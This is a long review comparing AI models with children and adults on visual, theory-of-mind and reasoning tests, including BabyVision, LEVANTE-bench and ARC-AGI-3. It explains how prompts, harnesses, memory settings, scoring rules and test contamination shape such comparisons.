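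Using code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 20 points and Kimi K2.6's by 29. A model can write a short program to enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or follow a line by its colour. These models could evidently work out how to find the answer, but couldn't reliably see it without code. A child solves the same puzzle by looking, so equal scores would not mean that they had used the same skill.

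The improvement without code is better evidence about the models' own vision. Qwen3.8-27B more than doubled the score of Qwen3.6-27B. Training is the most likely cause, because the two models are the same size, both answer in words, and Qwen says the newer one builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which is older than both.

Qwen does not say what in the training made the difference. BabyVision's questions have been public since January, so developers could have trained on these or similar puzzles. Heavy practice of that kind would raise the score without showing that a model can transfer what it learned to unfamiliar pictures. The 1,400 extra questions in the earlier experiment added less than five points, so a gain of 37 would have required far more practice, or better practice.

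A newer test suggests that the progress has not carried over to everything people see easily. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026) describes 522 tasks about what an image or video implies, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.5% and Kimi K3 25.5%, far below their BabyVision results with code. The marking is stricter than BabyVision's because an answer has to meet every point on a list, and the human score does not measure children's performance.

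### Six tasks with 1,547 children

BabyVision tested too few children to show which questions they found hard or what mistakes they made. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The children gave 309,108 answers in total. The data come from LEVANTE, a project that gives the same tests to children in several countries and shares the results.

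The tests are multiple-choice. In two of them, the child matches a word or a sentence to one of four pictures. Others cover mathematics, stories about what people believe and feel, and three-by-three grids of images with one missing. In the mental rotation task, the child sees a shape and two possible matches, a rotated copy and a mirror image.

Tan and colleagues tested 19 open-weight models and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. They did poorly on the grids, and all scored close to chance (50%) on mental rotation.

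A simple percentage would not be a fair summary of the children's results. The tests were adaptive, which means that a child who did well got harder questions, so two children could both get 70% right on very different questions. Tan and colleagues instead estimated an ability for each child, θ, and a difficulty for each question, δ, using this basic formula:

probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

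The probability that a child answers correctly depends only on how far her ability is above or below the question's difficulty. It is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if her ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. The full version also allows for lucky guesses. With estimates of each child's ability and each question's difficulty, the researchers can predict how every child would do on every question, including questions that child never saw.

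One of three comparisons between models and children looked at whole tasks. The tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for larger and more accurate models too, but the match was weaker than between two random halves of the children. The models' high vocabulary scores and very low rotation scores seem to account for much of the difference.

Within each task, Tan and colleagues checked whether models tended to do better on the questions that children found easier. The correlations were mostly positive but small. Children found multiplication and fractions especially hard, whereas the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children did better with flat silhouettes than with three-dimensional shapes, and the models did the reverse.

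The last comparison looked at which wrong answers they chose. For each question, the researchers worked out what share of children at a given level of ability chose each option, and did the same for each model's repeated attempts. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ d · log(d / m)

If d is the share of children who chose an option and m is the share of the model's attempts that chose it, the divergence is the sum, over all the options, of d times the natural logarithm of d/m. It is zero when the model's shares match the children's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of children choose the right answer, 30% choose a tempting wrong one and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that is also right 60% of the time, but chooses the tempting answer only 5% of the time and the other two 30% and 5% of the time, has a divergence of about 0.45 because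 its mistakes differ from the children's.

In mathematics, sentence understanding and the stories, larger models made choices more like those of high-ability children, while the smallest models resembled lower-ability children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and the grids, how closely the choices matched children's depended more on the particular model. In mental rotation, every model matched children fairly closely, but this means little because the task has only two options and the models were nearly guessing.

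The measure is less reliable with so few attempts. Tan and colleagues replaced zero with 10⁻¹², so if 5% of children choose an option that a model never chose, that option alone adds about 1.2 to the divergence. Yet a model that has a 5% chance of choosing the option on each attempt would never choose it in about 60% of sets of ten attempts. Some of the apparent differences between models and children may therefore come from running each model too few times.

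### Testing the explanations

Tan and colleagues resized every picture in LEVANTE-bench to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have held the models back. They acknowledge that other choices might have helped some models. Fine detail also matters in several BabyVision tasks, and the large gains with code would make sense if models needed to enlarge parts of the picture. But low resolution is a poor explanation for the failures in mental rotation. The models did worse with silhouettes than with three-dimensional shapes, even though silhouettes lose less detail when shrunk. Showing the same model the same pictures at several sizes would be a better test of whether resolution matters.

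Having to answer in words probably doesn't explain those failures either, since the answer was just the letter of one of two options. Most models also had to write a reason, but some smaller models gave only the letter and still scored close to chance. A model might still have gone wrong by reasoning in words about a shape that is hard to describe. Tan and colleagues tried several ways of prompting smaller models, including asking them to reason step by step, and none reliably beat chance at mental rotation. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning did no better. In the KiVA puzzles, too, models given the correct rule often failed to pick out the turned object.

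Tan and colleagues point out that networks built for vision can be very good at mental rotation. A neural network can therefore learn the skill from images, without a body. This weakens the idea that a learner must turn real objects over to understand rotation, though children may learn it that way. It also suggests that the problem lies in how general-purpose models learn to process images, or in how they pass visual information to the part that does the reasoning, rather than in neural networks as such.

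The overall pattern best fits a difference in the kind of experience that models and children have had. Text and captioned pictures used for training contain many explanations of fractions and names of objects, and the models did well on mathematics and vocabulary. Captions seldom depend on telling a shape from its mirror image or counting the exact number of blocks in a pile, but children have to notice such things when they put on shoes or share out toys. The jump between the two Qwen models also points to training, since they were the same size and used the same method of answering.

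Two studies of ordinary object recognition, both cited by Tan and colleagues, also suggest that the amount of experience is not decisive. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) examined how robust recognition becomes as children grow, in a paper subtitled "Children are like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks". Ayzenberg and colleagues (2025) describe young children's recognition as fast and robust. If children already recognise objects much as adults do, adults' many extra years of looking can't be essential to the skill.

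None of these studies varied the kind of experience while keeping everything else the same. Tan and colleagues wanted to include models trained on recordings of what children see, but had no access to one that could generate answers to their questions. With such a model, researchers could train one copy on a child's recordings and another on the same amount of captioned pictures from the internet, then give both the mental rotation task. If the copy trained on the recordings did better, the kind of experience would be a cause of the gap. If both stayed at chance, the explanation would have to include something that neither training set supplied, such as a child's control over what she looks at or the structure of her visual system at birth.

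## How instructions, interfaces and scoring affect the comparison

A gap between children and models can come from prior experience or from test conditions, such as the instructions, the scoring, or the tutorials and extra time that the children had in the arena game. Either can produce a gap without a difference in ability. To find out whether experience matters, researchers need learners with different, known histories, such as two copies of a model trained on different pictures. Testing the effect of conditions is usually much easier, because researchers can change them and test the same kind of learner again.

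### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a learner knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should do the same. For example, babies drop their favourite toys, but they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so clumsiness explains the dropped toys better than ignorance of gravity does.

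Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, or give people one of the machine's limitations. Where identical conditions would be unfair, they can adapt the task to each, just as they reward rats with water and children with stickers.

One of Firestone's cases involves image-recognition networks that confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The labels seemed bizarre, but the networks had to pick from a fixed list, while people could describe the pictures however they liked. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the networks' labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance. "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable choice for a pattern of black, white and grey bars if the other options are a bagel, a starfish and a school bus. However, people saw only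 a few labels at a time, while the networks had chosen from the whole list, and this made agreement easier.

Some differences between people and networks remain when the comparison is fairer. Firestone describes nine convolutional networks that could learn to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and people's limitations could not explain why they did better. The result is therefore better evidence of a real weakness in those networks, all of which date from 2020 or earlier.

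### Measuring children instead of imagining them

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. This habit can lead researchers to overlook the help that people get. Some studies tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind a plastic screen with strangers, then treated the difference in results as a difference between species.

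AI is sometimes held to standards that people would fail. Buckner cites critics who said that deep neural networks do not "really" learn because they cannot justify what they learned with formal definitions. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk.

Testing real children guards against this. In the arena game, some of the tasks the agents failed were also too hard for the average child.

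Children's scores can also be misleadingly low, and they probably were in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), which compared 11 language models with 73 children. One of the tests was the Sally-Anne task, which measures whether a child understands that someone can have a false belief. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, Anne moves it to a basket, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Children usually pass from about the age of four, yet the seven- and eight-year-olds in this study averaged only 0.45 out of 1.

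The children had to read the story on a screen, type their answers and explain them. The right place earned one point and a full explanation earned two more, so a child who typed only "box" got one of three points, a score of 0.33. Most of the models did better than the children, but some of that lead may have come from writing fuller explanations. In the usual version of the task, a four-year-old can show the same understanding by pointing to the right box.

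### Practice and ways of answering

Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences, which Millière and Rathkopf describe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), shows how much a little practice can change a result. In "The keys that the man whom the guests like holds are rusty", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". An earlier study found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received no examples or explanation.

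When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on. A model could hardly have learned English grammar from a few examples, so it probably learned from them what the task was. The original gap between models and people was therefore mostly a result of the test conditions.

Developmental psychologists call such obstacles task demands, meaning difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. At six to nine months, babies look towards objects that an adult names, before they can say the names themselves. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra demands hurt weaker models most, as they seem to do with younger children. They gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, four kinds of test,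 each in a less and a more demanding form.

| What the test measures | Less demanding form | More demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies with grids of digits | Choose from a list of answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting an obvious wrong answer | Choose between the right answer and the obvious one | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the probability the model gives the word | Measure it after asking which word is likely to come next |
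| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

In one question of the second kind, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the obvious answer is $3.

For every test except word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the effect of the extra demands with log odds:

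demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

p₁ is the share of correct answers on the less demanding form, and p₂ the share on the more demanding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gets 60% and 20%, and a large one gets 90% and 80%. The gap is about 1.8 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one.

The gap was smaller in larger models, as Hu and Frank had predicted, though the pattern was not statistically significant for the questions with an obvious wrong answer. They also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. Its abilities showed earlier on the less demanding forms.

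Guessing could account for part of the result on analogies. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by luck but will almost never write it by luck, so it will seem to have hidden ability. Word prediction and grammar are better evidence because their less demanding forms don't make guessing easier. The effect was clear for word prediction and only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046).

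Hu and Frank's findings matter for models trained on about as many words as a child encounters. These models are usually small and have had little training, so a demanding test is especially likely to underestimate their abilities. Hu and Frank did not test children, and they do not treat a small model as a copy of a young child.

### One prompt does not suit every model

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score even when the questions stay the same. Before their main comparison with children, Tan and colleagues tried different prompts on several small models. Depending on the prompt, the smallest Qwen model got between 28% and 57% of the mathematics questions right and between 48% and 84% of the vocabulary questions.

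No type of prompt was best for every task. Asking that model to reason step by step produced its highest mathematics score and its lowest vocabulary score. Worked examples, which had helped the models in Lampinen's study, produced its lowest mathematics score. On the picture grids, telling models they were experts raised one InternVL model's score by 13 points and lowered a smaller InternVL model's score by 20.

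Tan and colleagues used the same short prompt for every model in the main experiment, which treats the models alike but may understate what some of them can do. Trying many prompts on the test and keeping each model's best score would overstate their ability relative to children, whose scores aren't selected this way. It is fairer to choose the prompt using practice questions and report the score on new ones. The same method would be fairer for choosing the harness, which affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover.

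### Three ways to score the same answers

Besides counting correct answers, researchers can check whether a model finds the same questions hard as children do and whether its answers resemble theirs, as Tan and colleagues did. These scores can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Question | Children who got it right | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
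| 2 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Model A is as accurate as the children overall but does worst on the questions they find easiest. Model B is half as accurate, but the questions fall in the same order of difficulty for it as for the children. Neither accuracy nor order of difficulty would show whether a model chooses the same wrong answers as the children.

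Of the three scores, accuracy measures how well a model does on the test. The other two measure whether it finds roughly the same problems harder or easier as children do and whether it makes similar mistakes. Similarity on these is some evidence that the model solves the problems as children do, but a model can be very capable without resembling a child. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would probably score low on a scale that rates systems by their similarity to adult humans.

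In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 published experiments, mostly about common sense. The study shows how far a model's accuracy and its resemblance to people can diverge, although the human answers did not come from children. Many of the questions, such as how much one person is to blame for an accident, have no correct answer, so the researchers measured resemblance with R², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and the model's. It runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

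| Material | Best model's R² | R² between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%. The difference was not significant, but 11 experiments are too few to show that people and the model are equally accurate. A report could describe the model as close to human level based on accuracy, or as far from human-like based on R².

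Noisy human data do not seem to explain the low R². The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched those of the original participants better than Gemini's did (0.84 versus 0.62).

R² has a weakness too, because squaring a correlation removes its sign. In the invented example, Model A's results are the exact reverse of the children's, so they would count as a perfect match by this measure. Wu and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers, which would expose such a reversal, but for this they asked each model to predict how a group of people would respond. A model with enough information about people could do this well even if its own answers were quite different.

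### Tests that models may have read about

Psychologists have published many stories like the one about Sally and Anne, along with the answers. A model trained on them may answer correctly without inferring what Sally believes. This is a difference in prior experience, but researchers can address it by changing the test.

The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such change, which Tomer Ullman made in 2023. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved the original but often failed altered stories of this kind, as if it were repeating a familiar answer.

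Van Duijn's group gave the models three versions of their stories: the original, one with different names and objects, and a new story that tested the same idea. In the harder stories, the models had to work out what one character thought another believed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the children on the original but fell well below them on the new story. Only the models were given the rewritten versions, so children might also have found them harder.

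The larger models scored almost the same on the original and rewritten versions of another test, which covered sarcasm, white lies and other remarks that are not literally true. GPT-4 also did well on a test that had never been published. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore found signs of memorised answers on one kind of test and of more general skill on others.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the tests with newer models trained to reason before answering, and added new alterations because Ullman's were already public. These models were more robust than older ones to changes in the stories or prompts. The researchers think that the reasoning models are more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than that they reason about minds in a fundamentally new way.

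Another approach is to look inside a model, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They gave it stories about false beliefs, stories about outdated photographs, and computer code in which a copy of a list kept its old values after the original changed. Largely the same parts of the network responded when a belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the facts.

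The researchers then added the activity pattern for outdated photographs while the model processed a story about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer at least as strongly as the pattern from belief stories did. A memorised answer about Sally would not explain that. The model seems to have a general way of detecting that a record is out of date. But it may have learned this from many examples of all three kinds, so the result doesn't show how far it can transfer.

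Slight changes to a story may not rule out memorisation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a minor variation on a task in the training data could itself count as contamination, meaning test material that a model has already seen in training. A very different story avoids this problem, but if a model scores lower on it, the cause may be that the story is harder rather than that the model had relied on memorisation. Giving children the same new story would help to distinguish these explanations, since a story that is harder in itself should lower their scores too.

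### Checking a headline

These questions help to judge any claim that an AI system has beaten a child, or lost to one:

- Which system was it, and when did researchers test it?
- Did real children take the same test? How many were there, and how old were they?
- What instructions, practice, feedback and time did each side get?
- Could the children have failed because of the reading, typing or controls, or the model because of its prompt, harness or answer format?
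- Could the model use tools, such as a program for running code?
- Does the score measure correct answers, the order of difficulty or resemblance to people?
- Were the questions public before the model's training ended, and did both sides also try new ones?
- What relevant experience did the child and the model have before the test?

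## Learning an unexplained game and reusing what was learned

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, depend heavily on the harness and the human baseline. The best verified model scored 0.5% at launch, and by December one had scored 100%. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

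In these games the player has to find the rules by acting, whereas the older ARC puzzles, which children have also tried, come with solved examples. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. A good score therefore requires some transfer within the game.

The designers also tried to limit how much players could use prior knowledge. The games rely only on core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, collide and bounce. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". Cues like these helped adults in the platform game before researchers disguised it. To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared the length of a single program that could solve both with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the single program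 was less than half as long, the games were probably too similar.

### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people playing for the first time. For each level it completes:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. One that takes 9 would score 123%, which the limit reduces to 115%. (The equation printed in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

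Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 in this example. The final result is the average score over all the games.

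To save money, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The cutoff has little effect on the model's score, since finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

Under these rules, a model that matched people on the first level of a six-level game and got no further would score 1/21, or 4.8%, for that game. If it did this in about one game out of ten and scored zero in the rest, its average would be 0.5%.

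Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length, or run a program that tries thousands of imaginary moves, without penalty. A person can plan ahead too, but can't hold nearly as many possibilities in mind. The score measures how much a player learns from each move, but doesn't measure how much thinking that takes.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They varied in age, education and occupation, and received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. The results are a baseline for the general public, not for children, so they can't be used to determine whether children would have beaten any of the models.

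ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group, as it was for the children in the arena game. At least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. But on the 25 public games, people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

A score of 100% is also well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48%. ARC Prize had also removed or revised games that were too hard for people, but not games that were too hard for AI systems, which may explain part of the gap at launch.

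Some of the human results suggest that an early discovery helped people with the rest of a game. In one ten-level game, eight of the 11 players completed at least nine levels, and none of the other three got past the second. If each level had been a separate problem, more players would probably have stopped in the middle. This is only indirect evidence of transfer, though, because the eight may have been better at every level.

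### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished games. At launch, it gave every model the same short prompt, telling it only that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly over the summer.

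| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

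Reaching almost 100% meant using few actions as well as finishing the games. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas a human tester cost less than $25 a game.

ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems that work without an internet connection, which excludes models available only through a company's servers. The competing systems have far less computing power. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that ran a compressed version of an open Qwen model on a single graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

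### Remembering earlier reasoning

When OpenAI's staff looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the moves and some short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with less and less of the early evidence.

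OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so each setting's contribution is unclear.

These results and the 7.8% in the table come from different games. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, so the new settings improved results by a factor of about three, not five.

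OpenAI uses these settings in its own products. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting settings that are available to all users and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3". He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported their settings and costs.

By September, ARC Prize was testing models in two ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long records. At medium reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. Maximum reasoning raised the standard score to only 62.7%, so keeping earlier reasoning helped this model more than thinking longer on each turn.

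### Writing the rules as a program

Other developers went further and told models how to investigate a game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the game's rules as a computer program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes code that predicts how each action will change them.

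Suppose a blue square moves two cells to the right whenever the player presses a certain key. The model writes that rule into the program, which then reproduces every move so far. Then the square stops beside a grey line, although the program predicted that it would keep going. The model adds a rule that grey lines block movement and checks that the new version still fits the earlier moves. Once the predictions are reliable, the model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves, and act in the real game only to carry out that sequence.

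Schema reached 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the developers reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, whereas a person had only one attempt.

Several other harnesses use similar methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, which scored 99.9% on the public games. Retrodict requires the model to show that a proposed rule fits the recorded history before taking more actions based on it. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, running in a general system for long programming tasks, completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%.

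Scores on the public games need extra caution, because developers can study those games while building a harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this problem using a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. None of the harnesses above does that, but their designers may have chosen methods that suit these 25 games in particular.

A model can also keep what it has learned in files. In Frieder's system, the model tests ideas with a few moves at a time and writes down the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth using again. The files remain available when the context fills up and the model has to start a new one. The test games don't change the model's weights, so all its learning during the test takes place in the context and the files.

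### Did the models already have the ability?

One interpretation is that the models could transfer what they learned from level to level all along, but the official harness prevented it. OpenAI's experiment supports this. The two settings gave GPT-5.6 Sol no advice about the games and did not change its weights. If a psychologist could erase a child's thoughts after every move, her low score would not be evidence that she was poor at transfer.

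With better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Schema, a harness that had the model identify objects, write rules, test them against the record and plan with them, added another 57 points, bringing the score on the same games to 95.35%. People had worked out that method, so the harness supplied part of the ability, as well as the memory, for the models of July 2026.

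GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with an adapter that preserved its reasoning but contained no instructions on how to investigate. ARC Prize observed that the model described each game in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. Without being prompted, it did much of what Schema had made earlier models do.

ARC Prize had predicted something like this in its technical report. Step-by-step reasoning in words began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it without being prompted. ARC Prize expected the same to happen with the best ideas from harnesses.

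This also makes it hard to say how novel the games were for GPT-6 Astra. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of artificial games in the same format. Gemini 3 Deep Think had already shown a sign of such familiarity with the older ARC puzzles. Given a grid of numbers, it correctly referred to the colours that ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. No similar evidence has emerged about GPT-6 Astra and the new games. Its score shows that it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but not how much the games differed from what it had seen in training.

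The models of early 2026 are harder to judge. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a version of one of these other games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The harness therefore carried over to one of the two games, although ARC Prize concludes that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

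The same result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play at least one game almost perfectly. ARC Prize therefore rules out perception as the limiting factor. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), however, argues in its subtitle that perception matters more than planning. Perception can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its score tripled while it still received the same kind of text grids.

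Image input may matter more for smaller models. ARC Prize describes a mid-year entry by Tufa Labs that used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The team attributed its improvement to image input and a better underlying model, and found that hand-made tools lowered the score.

### Testing reuse directly

A high score on the later levels of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a player reused earlier discoveries, but it doesn't show how much those discoveries helped. Measuring that would require some players to start on a late level without having played the earlier ones, which the games don't allow.

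Mark Edmonds and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2018 with a virtual escape room. The player has to find every sequence of lever movements that opens the door. In some rooms, one lever releases two others, either of which unlocks the door. In the rest, either of two levers releases a third, which unlocks it. The levers change places from room to room but the pattern stays the same, so remembering where to push doesn't help.

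Some of the adults practised in rooms with three working levers before moving to a room with four, while others began with four. The practice helped, so people had carried the pattern over to a lock with different levers. The pattern they learned is an overhypothesis, like a child's belief that a new blicket detector will probably need two blocks.

Reinforcement-learning agents could learn to open individual locks but showed little sign of transferring the pattern to new ones. Training was their only source of information about what the rooms had in common. The adults had opened doors, drawers and padlocks for years, and probably assumed that an experimenter who showed them several rooms in a row was giving them related problems.

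In 2020, Edmonds and colleagues built that expectation into a program. It assumed from the start that the rooms shared an abstract structure and that some features of the levers would behave consistently, and it used Bayes' rule to infer which structure it faced. Its pattern of improvement resembled people's, and it transferred what it had learned between rooms much better than the standard agents did. A learner with the right assumptions can therefore solve the task without any experience outside the game. It remains unclear whether an agent could acquire those assumptions from sufficiently varied experience. The human players were adults, so the study doesn't show when children acquire them.

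Agents based on language models start with far more general knowledge, and they can save a record of one task to use in the next. But more saved experience may not always help them.

A saved lesson can mislead an agent when it holds in some cases but not others, so the agent has to judge where it applies. In *Minecraft*, a wooden pickaxe can mine stone but gets nothing from iron ore. An agent that had noted only that the wooden pickaxe works could waste time on the ore, while an agent with no notes might look for a better tool. Adults made a similar mistake with the blicket detector when they kept assuming that one block was enough to activate it.

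Researchers can measure how much saved lessons help by running the same agent on new tasks with and without them. A higher score with the lessons is good evidence of transfer if the agent worked them out itself on different tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of the agent's own ability to generalise if people wrote them.
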